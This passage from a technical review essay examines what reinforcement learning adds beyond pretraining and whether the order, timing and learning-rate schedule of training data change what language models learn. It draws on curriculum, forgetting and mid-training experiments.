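How much RL achieves also depends on pretraining. Zhang and colleagues controlled the pretraining of their small models, using 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the training problems were. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

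Another experiment tested how much pretraining a model needs in a new setting. The arithmetic stayed the same but the story changed, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting but only problems with two operations in the other. RL then covered problems of every length in both settings.

When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems of 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The models' correct solutions to long problems also had different structures from those in the first setting, so the models were not simply copying familiar solutions with new nouns. Pretraining apparently had to supply the basic pieces in the second setting before RL could learn to combine them. The 1% threshold comes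 from an artificial corpus, and there is no reason to expect the same number for web text.

Zhang and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL, training on problems of 11 to 14 operations in both stages. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the computation on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations, but the longest problems needed more RL.

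The comparison gave both methods the same amount of computation but not the same information. Mid-training used next-token prediction on worked solutions, whereas RL had to discover its solutions from the reward. Mid-training's advantage therefore comes partly from having been given solutions. This is a good reason to train on worked solutions before RL where they exist, but it is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has solved.

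### How the findings fit together

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models could do before RL. A base model that solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts leaves almost no room for pass@256 to rise, so RL can only make its solutions more reliable. If a model solves some problems only rarely, or can get partial credit for them, RL can build on those successes until the model solves problems it almost never solved before. If it has neither rare successes nor partial credit, as with the seven-digit multiplication or the unfamiliar story setting, RL fails unless someone supplies examples. Zhang and colleagues explain the disagreement in much the same way. The explanation also fits the results of Bansal and colleagues, who found that RL on an early checkpoint increased the number of problems solved within 32 tries.

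The difference between making success more likely and making it possible is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so no pass@k test of feasible size would detect the ability. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice the ability to do the whole task is new.

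The experiments barely test large models or repeated interaction, both of which could matter a great deal for current systems. Their models have between 100 million and 32 billion parameters, and most answer a single question in one go. Yue and colleagues suggest that more RL, better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment might produce reasoning the base model lacks, but they leave open whether longer training would eventually be enough.

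Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models, because the developers don't release the base versions. The developers could, but it would be expensive on long tasks. Ord guessed that o3 used a million tokens per attempt on such tasks. At that rate, measuring pass@256 on one problem takes 256 million tokens. Even if every attempt fails, the base model's success rate could still be as high as 1%.

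## Whether the order of training examples changes what is learned

How much RL can add depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Developers choose both the content and the order of the pretraining text, though the order would make no difference to an ideal learner.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and a Bayesian learner starts by giving each possibility a weight of 1/2. After each toss, it multiplies each weight by the probability of the result. One head and one tail leave the fair coin with a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/32 and the biased coin with 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32. The fair coin's probability is therefore 4/7, whichever result came first. Order also makes no difference for any other exchangeable data, meaning data for which every ordering of the same examples is equally probable. But the post *the training example lie bracket* points out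 that this doesn't hold for neural networks trained by gradient descent.

### Why two updates do not commute

Take two examples, A and B. Let g be the gradient of the loss on an example, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. With a learning rate of η, an update on A moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_A. The next update uses the gradient of B at this new point, which is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two orders therefore lead to:

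A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss on A is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the loss on B is 2(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Training on A and then B moves w to 0.1 and then to −0.34. Training on B and then A moves it to −0.4 and then to −0.26. The first result minus the second is −0.08, which matches the formula, 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4). In both cases, w ends up closer to the best value for the last example than it would have in the other order.

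Swapping two neighbouring examples has a tiny effect, because the effect scales with η², which is only 10⁻⁸ at a realistic learning rate of η = 10⁻⁴. But exchanging two phases of k updates each takes k² swaps of neighbours, so the effect grows roughly as (ηk)². For phases of 1,000 updates, that factor is 10⁻². The order of long phases can therefore matter even if shuffling the examples within each phase hardly does.

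*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) tested the formula on real networks with only one update on each task. For learning rates up to 0.01, the measured difference was 99 to 100% of the predicted one. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) tested longer runs by training language models on two datasets in both orders and measuring the loss on a third. In instruction fine-tuning, the formula predicted the better order correctly 98.1% of the time with one update per dataset and 73.1% with 20. In 1,020 trials on a Llama model, its accuracy was 81.5% after 20 updates per dataset and 65.3% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

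Most of these tests trained only part of the final layer, about 1 to 2% of the parameters. The formula proves that order has an effect, but its predictions become unreliable within dozens of updates, and a pretraining run has many thousands. We therefore need experiments to find out how much order matters in practice.

### What a curriculum could change

The idea of a curriculum is older than modern language models. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks on English sentences in phases of increasing complexity, and called this "starting small". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the term "curriculum learning" in 2009 and tested the idea on tasks such as recognising shapes.

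A different order could have three kinds of effect:

- *Speed*: the model reaches the same score after fewer updates.
- *Final performance*: the model has a better score once it has trained on all the data.
- *Choice of solution*: the model fits the data equally well but behaves differently on new inputs.

A comparison made halfway through training can't tell a gain in speed from a gain in final performance.

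The effect of order is hard to test on its own. Many curricula also omit some text or repeat some more often, which changes the data mix. Two runs on the same data also differ because they start from different random parameters, so a small gain in a single run may be due to chance.

### Curricula on small corpora

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words, closer to the amount of language a child hears. Many entrants have tried to imitate how children's language input becomes more complex with age. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews these attempts. Hand-made orders, which sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, did not consistently improve results, but orders based on measurements from a model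 had a substantial effect.

One such method orders the training data by estimates of how much each example influences a model's predictions. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.42 percentage points over random order for RoBERTa models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. For Llama models, which predict the next token, the largest gain was 4.62 points. These are the best results from several curricula and datasets, so the typical gain is smaller.

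Examples with more influence tended to be easier, so the method partly matches the traditional idea of difficulty. But the researchers suggest that the gains may come from training dynamics rather than from any resemblance to how children learn. BabyLM models also usually go through their small corpus several times, whereas large models see most of their text once, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary pretraining.

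### A curriculum before random order

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested curricula on larger models and more data. They trained over 200 models on English web text and measured each document's difficulty in six ways: compressibility, vocabulary variety, readability, length, tokens per word, and perplexity under another model.

In the simplest test, models with 500 million parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens sorted from easy to hard. Most orders beat random order for about the first 4 billion tokens, then the difference shrank. Sorting by vocabulary variety gave a best score 1.8% above the random baseline's and needed 17.9% fewer updates. Sorting by perplexity helped early but hurt later, perhaps because the texts with the highest perplexity were noisy as well as difficult.

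The curriculum worked better as a warm-up, followed by 10 billion new tokens in random order. The largest gain was 3.5%, but that model started the random phase from its best checkpoint, saved before it had trained on the hardest texts. Starting from the last checkpoint gave a gain of 2.6%, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of order because both models had by then trained on the same text.

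The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' longest test, which also started from the best checkpoint and found a gain of about 3.1 percentage points after 100 billion tokens. To separate the effect of order from the effect of leaving out difficult text, they took the text that some models had seen before their best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained new models on it. The new models did better than the random baseline but worse than the models trained on the same text in order. So leaving out difficult text explains part of the gain, and order seems to explain the rest.

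Some of the other curricula also changed the data mix. In those with quadratic pacing, about a quarter of the tokens came from the hardest tenth of the text.

The study ran six of its most successful curricula three times each. The average gains were larger than the variation between runs, with little overlap. But the warm-up experiments were not among the six, so the headline figures of 3.5% and 3.1% were not checked this way. The tests were also difficult for models this small. On WinoGrande, which has two possible answers per question, a 500-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored about 49%, no better than guessing. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.0% from the warm-up, which is some evidence that the benefit persists at larger sizes, though it may not stay constant.

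### The same samples in a different order

In a longer experiment, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) kept the training samples fixed and changed only their order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics* describes how they trained models from the open Pythia family on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They sorted samples of 2,048 tokens by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variety, and compared these orders with random order. They tested all four orders on models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, but only verb variety and random order on a model with 1 billion parameters.

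To find out whether the order of examples changes the course of training, the researchers took 14 measurements of the parameters at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that divides a run into five phases. The smallest networks went through the same phases under every order but spent different amounts of time in them. So these orders did not seem to create new stages of learning, although a statistical model with only five phases could miss finer differences.

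Order had clearer effects on stability. In models with up to 70 million parameters, random order usually gave noisier gradients, meaning that they varied more from batch to batch relative to their average size. In models with up to 160 million parameters, it also led to a sharp change in the output layer late in training, as a few directions came to dominate it. The loss of these small models fell and then rose. The curricula largely prevented this, but the differences had mostly disappeared by 410 million parameters and were also small at 1 billion.

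The effects on grammar were uneven. The table shows the percentage of correct choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence; guessing would give 50%. One test covers questions such as "what did she buy?", in which the object moves to the front, and the other covers phrases such as "at most".

| Test and training order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, by verb variety | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
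| Questions, random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Quantifiers, by word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| Quantifiers, random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Sorting by verb variety raised the question scores by about 9 points on average, but almost all of the gain was in the three smallest models. Sorting by word frequency lowered the quantifier scores by about 14 points on average. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because they showed differences, so the results exaggerate the typical effect. To check the phases, they trained models from three random seeds, but only at the two smallest sizes. Even in random order, the quantifier score fell from 95.3% to 85.6% between the two largest models, so gaps of ten points between single runs could be due to chance.

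Reversing the verb-variety order of the training data for a 31-million-parameter model lowered its average accuracy on eight other benchmarks and removed its late advantage, which suggests that the direction mattered. But at the end of training, the reversed model's output layer was still more stable than that of the model trained in random order, so an easy-to-hard order can't be the whole explanation.

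The orders used the same samples, but they also differed in when the model trained on each kind of text. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put more computer code early and more general web text late. An experiment could separate difficulty from subject matter by sorting the samples within each source and keeping the proportions of the sources constant throughout training.

Fine-tuning has no general rule for ordering examples either. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reordered 20,000 mathematics problems and found that neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order was consistently better. When the problems were sorted by number of reasoning steps, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.9% on grade-school mathematics with the longest problems first, 60.4% with the shortest first and 62.5% in random order. On harder competition problems, both sorted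 orders beat random, and shortest-first was slightly better than longest-first.

Each benchmark had only 512 test problems, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of up to about 3 points. Many of the reported gains are no larger than that. The 8-point gain is more convincing on its own, but it is one of the largest from 120 comparisons with the baseline.

### Reordering an identical warm-up

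In *What Should Data Teach?* (September 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues chose the early training data to teach one skill. If "dax" is followed by 7 in a text and appears again later, a model should be able to retrieve the 7. It has to link the 7 to the word before it, find the earlier "dax" when the word comes up again, and copy the 7. The researchers selected natural texts that train the linking and finding operations.

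They then trained a model with 160 million parameters on the same selected texts in three different orders. The table gives its perplexity (lower is better) after 2.5 billion tokens.

| Order of the warm-up texts | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking and finding, then mostly finding | 7.669 | 18.383 | 4.043 | 41.425 |
| Mixed together | 7.687 | 18.427 | 4.056 | 41.372 |
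| Mostly finding, then linking and finding | 7.702 | 18.424 | 4.070 | 41.276 |

The best order had an overall perplexity 0.24% lower than the mixed order and 0.43% lower than the reverse, but on web text the ranking was the opposite. Each order had only one run, so these differences could be chance. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the curriculum from three sets of starting parameters, and the gain ranged from 1.00% to 1.58%. The set-up was different, but that spread of 0.58 percentage points is larger than the whole effect of reordering the warm-up.

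Their longest experiment gives stronger evidence that early data can have a lasting effect. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, starting with 1.2 billion tokens of selected text. The comparison model saw the same tokens, but with the selected text in its ordinary positions. The first model finished with a perplexity of 12.503, compared with 12.558 for the other, and had fallen below the other's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens.

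The final difference in loss is 0.4%, or about 0.006 bits per token. Loss falls so slowly late in training that this difference corresponds to 18 billion tokens. The early gain seems real, since all three sets of starting parameters showed a gain after 3 billion tokens, but the gain at 100 billion tokens comes from a single pair of runs. In a related test, the gain at 3 billion tokens was about 0.9%, so the advantage had roughly halved by the end.

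### Early data as inductive bias

If early data have lasting effects, they can act as an inductive bias, much as the architecture does. A network that has learned to copy from earlier text starts the rest of its training with different weights and may find different solutions. This is why some researchers train models on code, formal languages or cellular automata before ordinary text. Such data contain few facts about the world, but predicting them may teach general operations, such as applying a rule repeatedly or keeping track of nested brackets.

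*PRECOCIAL* provides some support for this, since the choice of synthetic sequences affected how well its models later predicted Wikipedia text. However, it varied the data itself, so it does not isolate the effect of order. A direct test would be to train models on the same synthetic sequences before the text, mixed into it, or after it. A Bayesian learner would reach the same beliefs in all three cases, but a neural network probably would not, since ending with synthetic sequences could overwrite some of what it had learned about language.

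The Pythia experiment accidentally tested putting code first. GitHub code scored low on all three measures, so all three curricula tended to place it early. Yet ordering by verb variety helped with some kinds of grammar, ordering by word frequency hurt others, and ordering by the age at which people learn words had no consistent effect. Starting with code was therefore not enough to improve a model's grammar. The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning or programming, where code seems more likely to help.

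There is also evidence that training order can change which patterns a model learns easily. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained small models on 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order, such as whether the verb came before or after the object. The models trained on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words, either in random order or starting with the shortest.

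The researchers then ranked the languages by how well each type of model predicted them. For most types, adding the curriculum changed the results more than changing the random seed did. For LSTMs, the correlation between results with and without the curriculum was only 0.04 on short sentences. The curriculum also tended to make the rankings less like the distribution of word orders in real languages, although one might expect the opposite from imitating how children learn.

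This is the best evidence here that order affects the choice of solution, but the experiment did not change order alone. In the curriculum, models went through the sentences of each length twice, except in the last stage, which continued until results stopped improving. Three quarters of the sentences in that stage had eight words, so the models probably had much more practice with long sentences. This may be why they got worse at predicting short ones. The models and languages were also tiny, and it is unclear whether a large model's word-order preferences would change in the same way.

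### Forgetting

When a model trains on new data, it can lose some of what it learned from earlier data. Researchers measure this forgetting as the increase in loss on task A after the model trains on task B. In the one-parameter example, the loss on A rises from 0.405 after the update on A to 0.898 after the update on B, so the forgetting is 0.493.

Most of this has little to do with order. If the model trains on B first and A second, its loss on A is still 0.794, because the two examples pull the parameter in opposite directions. The order accounts for a difference of only 0.104. A model can therefore forget a lot even when reversing the order would help very little.

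Random order limits forgetting because every kind of text keeps reappearing during training. A strict curriculum lacks this protection because easy text doesn't return once the model has moved on. El-Naggar and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by adding a sample from each earlier length to every new stage, with each sample making up 5% of the stage's data. Zhang and colleagues tried a less strict curriculum that went from easy to hard ten times, with new text each time. When they sorted the text by how well it compressed, the model's best score was 2.2% higher than the random baseline's, and it reached the baseline's best result in 41.7% fewer updates. But with most other measures of difficulty, this design was no better than random order, so repeated exposure to easy text isn't enough to make every curriculum work.

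### Critical periods

In biology, a critical period is a time when an animal must have a certain experience to develop normally. An equivalent in a neural network would be a stretch of training after which the network could no longer learn the same thing from the same data.

Chen and colleagues found that timing matters, but not that the effects of poor timing are permanent. They began training on selected text and varied how long this phase lasted, while keeping the total data the same. After 3 billion tokens, perplexity was lowest when the phase had lasted 1.2 billion tokens, and higher when it had lasted 0.6 or 2 billion. They also compared text selected for its influence on the finding operation while a model was still learning it with text selected for its influence after the model had learned it. The first kind gave 2.57% lower perplexity after 1.2 billion tokens, but this comparison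 changed which texts the models saw as well as when they saw them.

But the model trained in the ordinary order also learned the skill. Researchers chose 272 cases that this model had failed early in training. After 1.2 billion tokens, neither it nor the model trained with the curriculum still failed any of them for lack of this skill. This looks like a period when certain data are especially useful rather than a strict critical period. Most benchmark scores improve during the phase of Pythia training that researchers call "critical", from about 10,000 to 100,000 updates, but the name doesn't mean that later training can't make up for what a model missed.

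A better test would withhold one kind of text from a model until late in training, then provide the same total amount that a comparison model received without the delay. If the first model never caught up, even with equally large updates, that would be good evidence of a critical period.

### Traces of training order

The order of two updates affects the final parameters, and for small steps the formula gives the direction of the difference. *Commutator Memory* (2026) measures the effect on behaviour as an ordering gap, the difference in held-out loss between a model trained on A then B and one trained on B then A. In the 100-billion-token experiment, the two models had seen the same text and still differed, which shows that this kind of gap can persist through a long period of further training.

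Detecting this trace requires a second model for comparison. A single model could also carry information about when it learned something. For example, if it has partly forgotten its early data, its loss will tend to be higher on early examples than on equally difficult recent ones, so an outsider could roughly guess their order. The model might also represent the time of learning separately from how well it remembers. To test this, researchers could train a model on similar facts at different stages, train it further until it recalls them all equally well, and then check whether its internal activity still distinguishes the older facts from the newer ones.

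## Why selected data are placed late in pretraining

The most common curriculum in current pretraining orders data by quality rather than difficulty. Many developers, including the K2 Team, raise the share of their best text in mid-training. One reason is that a model has less time to forget what it learns last. But the learning rate has usually fallen by then, so the best text changes the model less than earlier data do.

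### Late-stage data mixes

The Allen Institute for AI releases the data and code for its OLMo models, so their recipes are unusually well documented. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that adding a specialised data mix while the learning rate was falling significantly improved results on many benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers the next generation, describes a separate mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens. These included 10.7 billion tokens from one collection of synthetic mathematics, 5 billion from a set of instructions and answers, and about 1.9 billion from a mix of synthetic reasoning examples. The team judged candidate mixes partly by fine-tuning models trained on them. It also removed text that overlapped with test questions, which could raise scores without improving the model.

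Some recipes use their best data when the learning rate is already very low. *PLM* (2025) describes a small model trained on 2.48 trillion tokens. The team moved to smaller, better datasets as the learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. After this drop, the team added instruction-like data and increased the share of the best text again.

These reports are good evidence that the selected data help, but they don't show that the data help most when used late in pretraining. A fair test has to compare runs that use the same data at different points.

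### What remains of an update

Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient before each update and applies weight decay separately. If η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay and u the rescaled gradient, each step changes the parameters θ to

(1 − ηλ) × θ − η × u

Weight decay favours late data because every step shrinks the contribution of all earlier updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks it by the product of the two, or 0.003%. If the learning rate stays constant, about 37% of an update remains after 33,000 steps and about 5% after 100,000.

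If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 100,000 steps, later updates start smaller, but weight decay also weakens because it is multiplied by the same learning rate. The table shows how much of an update remains at the end of training, as a percentage of a full-sized update.

| Steps before the end | Constant rate | Falling rate: size when made | Falling rate: what remains at the end |
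|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 100 | 22 |
| 58,000 | 18 | 58 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 1 | 1 |

The last updates contribute most when the learning rate is constant. If the rate falls during training, updates made about 58,000 steps before the end contribute most, and the last thousand steps contribute almost nothing.

This calculation estimates how much of an update remains, which can differ from how much of the knowledge the model retains. If later batches cover the same material, the model can keep the knowledge long after the first update has faded. Later training can also disrupt what the model learned while most of the original update is still there.

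Developers lower the learning rate because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction, and smaller steps let the noise average out. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training to following a river through a valley. At a high learning rate, the model moves downstream but bounces between the valley walls. When the rate falls, the model settles towards the river and the loss drops quickly, revealing progress the model had already made. In one comparison in *Straight to Zero* (2025), lowering the rate linearly to zero gave a result about 0.84% better than the best warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end.

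### Sorting data by quality

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this conflict in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. They ordered the documents either randomly or from lowest to highest quality, as scored by a classifier. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a much lower loss on high-quality text. This advantage shrank, and eventually almost disappeared, as they lengthened the learning rate's decline or lowered its final value.

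Their main remedy was to keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of the last six saved copies of the model, giving later copies more weight. Averaging removes some of the noise without shrinking the updates. They also tried this with mid-training, using 29 billion tokens of less filtered text followed by 5 billion of better text. The table gives average percentage scores on eight benchmarks. In the mid-training column, "random" means shuffled within each stage, and "sorted" means sorted across both stages.

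| Order | Learning rate | One dataset | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Falling | 50.56 | 47.49 |
| Sorted | Falling | 50.34 | 48.01 |
| Random | Constant, with averaging | 49.94 | 47.71 |
| Sorted | Constant, with averaging | 50.95 | 48.69 |

Sorting the data and averaging the last copies of the model beat the usual method by 0.4 points on the single dataset and 1.2 points in mid-training. Combining both with a moderate decline in the learning rate, to around a third of its peak, did better still, beating random order with the usual decline by 1.64 points.

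The smaller differences could be noise. Between the first two rows of the single-dataset column, the score on one science test changed by 3.3 points, although the average changed by only 0.2. The mid-training gain is more convincing, but it depended on the order of the lower-quality text. With averaging, sorting only the best data, the final 5 billion tokens, gave 47.45%, slightly worse than no sorting, while sorting each stage separately gave the full 48.69%. Luo and colleagues suggest that putting the worst documents first gives the model time to forget them.

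They also think the falling learning rate explains why earlier studies of curricula found only small gains, since those studies mostly used cosine schedules. At least one complete training recipe already uses their remedy. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers sorted the text within each source, kept the proportions of the sources fixed, and finished by training at a constant learning rate and averaging six saved copies of the model.

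### When the learning rate should fall

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with over 250 runs. They held the amount of selected data fixed and changed both when the model saw it and when the learning rate fell. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which between 10% and 48% were mathematics. No mathematical text appeared more than once.

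The researchers compared saving all the mathematics for a final stage with introducing it earlier, mixed with web text. Mixing gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout these 21 billion tokens, but saving the mathematics for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. They found the same reversal in a 3-billion-parameter model that used only some of its parameters for each token.

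The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when mathematical data were introduced and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 comparisons, the best schedule lowered the rate over the final 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics, which worked better than either a constant rate or a decline that began as soon as the mathematics was introduced.

However, the researchers judged success by the loss on mathematical text. Concentrating the mathematics at the end generally raised the loss on web text under both learning rate schedules. A developer who wants a general model may therefore prefer to mix the two kinds of text to some extent, even if the model does slightly worse on mathematics.

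*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar interaction in benchmark scores. The model's developers raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, this produced the best score of four set-ups. With a cosine schedule, whose learning rate was already low by then, the extra curated data slightly lowered the score.

Keeping the learning rate high may also improve the model after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate never fell during pretraining. The schedule that gives the best results at the end of pretraining may therefore not give the best results after fine-tuning.

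### The training re-evaluation curve

Testing every position for the best data in a large run would take too much compute. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, propose a guide that takes less. They run a finished model on the batches it trained on, in their original order, and plot its loss on each. If the batches come from the same random mix, they are equally difficult on average, so where the curve dips, the final model fits the data from that part of training especially well. They hypothesize that the best data should go where the curve is lowest.

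They tested this with 610-million-parameter models trained on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mix rich in code. For each of three learning rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mix in a different tenth of the run. Under every schedule, the model that did best on new code-rich text was the one trained on the code mix where the curve was lowest.

The most informative schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The re-evaluation curve was lowest before the cut, and placing the code there gave the lowest loss. The ordinary training loss fell quickly after the cut, which could be mistaken for a sign that the code belonged there. But that fall must have come mostly from the weights settling at the lower learning rate, with little new learning from the last batches.

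To use the curve for planning, developers have to predict it before training. Bergsma and colleagues start with the share of each update that survives to the end, calculated as in the AdamW example. If t is the fraction of training completed when the model sees a batch, and c(t) is the surviving share on a suitable scale, the predicted shape is

1 − √c(t) × tᵐ

The factor tᵐ reduces the effect of early data because later training changes the rest of the network, which makes early updates less useful even if they survive. The researchers fitted a rule for the exponent m on models with 111 million parameters. The shapes this rule predicted correlated at about 0.98 with the real ones in models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

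Their largest test used a model with 3.9 billion parameters that had trained on 900 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero. They raised the rate again, trained on 18 billion more tokens, and placed 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text either halfway through this extra training or at the end. Halfway was better at all three learning rates they tried, but the differences were small, and at the highest rate both placements left the model worse than before the extra training. Adding the same data about 97% of the way through the original run worked as well as the best of these attempts, without the extra training.

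The curve may also explain a result from Meta's Llama 3. Meta added training questions from a grade-school mathematics benchmark at the very end of pretraining, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model a lot but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate already near zero, so it could hardly have learned anything from the questions. That seems right, although the larger model probably also had less to gain from grade-school problems.

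A low point on the curve means that the model fits those batches well, which could partly reflect memorisation. The researchers found that the curve was a good guide to where to place data within one training set-up, but a poor way to compare set-ups.

### A scaling law for data quality

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, approach the same problem mathematically. They use a simplified model of training, a form of linear regression, in which high-quality data are data with less random error in their labels. The loss above the best possible value is then roughly proportional to

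T^(−s) + η × ∫ K(T − t) × σ²(t) / b(t) dt

The first term is what the model has yet to learn. It falls as the training time T grows, and s depends on how easy the task is. The second term adds up the noise from every update. σ²(t) is the noise in the data at time t, and b(t) is the batch size. Larger batches reduce noise by averaging over more examples. K shrinks with the time since the update, so noise from recent updates has the largest effect.

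If the batch size and learning rate stay constant, the cleanest data should therefore come last. But developers can also use smaller batches for clean data. If the selected data have a quarter of the noise of ordinary data, cutting the batch size from 4,000 to 1,000 sequences keeps the noise in each update the same and gives the model four times as many updates from the same tokens. Zhu and colleagues prove that when noise is the main limit on learning, the best plan is to make this cut, and the timing of the clean data then doesn't matter. When the number of updates is the main limit, the clean data should come last, and batches should stay small until near the end, then increase.

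They turned this into a mid-training recipe that cuts the batch size when the selected data begin, holds it there, then raises it. A model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token, scored 51.5% on average after 108 billion tokens of mid-training with this recipe, compared with 49.8% with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and 48.5% with a cosine schedule. With public data and no tuning of the stages, the recipe beat the best alternative by 5.3 points for a model of the same design and by 3.3 points for one with 600 million parameters. The smaller batches lengthened training by 10 to 20%.

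Extra updates alone don't explain the gain, because a constant small batch did worse. On ordinary pretraining data, cutting the batch size gave a slightly lower score than only raising it, which also fits the theory. But the language-model experiments varied how the models trained on selected data, not when. The claim about placement therefore rests on the simplified model, where good data differ from bad only in how noisy they are. Real mid-training data also differ in subject matter.

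### The case for early reasoning data

Advice from an Nvidia study seems to contradict late placement. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should include reasoning data from the start of pretraining, because later fine-tuning can't make up for leaving them out. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The baseline model had no added reasoning data. For the others, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers, which came from a large, varied collection, a small, high-quality one, or both.

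After pretraining, the baseline averaged 52.7% and the model trained on both collections averaged 64.1%. All the models were then fine-tuned on reasoning examples. On a harder set of tests, the baseline averaged 26.6%, or 34.0% with twice as much fine-tuning data. The model pretrained on the small collection reached 37.3%, and the one pretrained on both reached 51.0%. After RL, the model pretrained on both collections scored 56.7% and the baseline scored 37.9%. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%, respectively.

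Such a large gap is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from comparing models pretrained with and without reasoning data. None of the study's main comparisons puts the same reasoning data at the beginning of one model's pretraining and at the end of another's. Mid-training also comes before fine-tuning, so a developer who adds reasoning data then is not waiting until fine-tuning, which is the plan that failed.

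The comparison with fine-tuning didn't equalise the amount of reasoning data either. The other models were trained on 200 billion tokens of it. The 4.8 million fine-tuning examples would have to average about 42,000 tokens each to match that, but the limit was 32,000. Even with doubled fine-tuning data, the baseline was probably trained on far less reasoning text.

The two collections also differed in how much they were repeated. The small one had 1.2 million examples, which would total only about 38 billion tokens even at 32,000 tokens each, so the model pretrained on it must have gone through it at least five times. The large one had 336 billion tokens and needed no repetition, and its advantage may come partly from this, not just from its variety. Akter and colleagues then used the small collection for fine-tuning, and the model pretrained on both collections had already seen it. This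 could help explain why that model did better than the one pretrained only on the large collection after fine-tuning but not before.

Both final models went through the same RL, so differences in RL training don't explain the gap between them. But the baseline may have adapted badly to the new style of answer. Its average on two broad knowledge tests fell from 47% after pretraining to 39% after fine-tuning and RL, while the other model's rose from 54% to 65%. The test set-up changed between these stages, so the drop may not be a real loss of knowledge. Still, it suggests that some of the final gap reflects how well each model adapted to fine-tuning.

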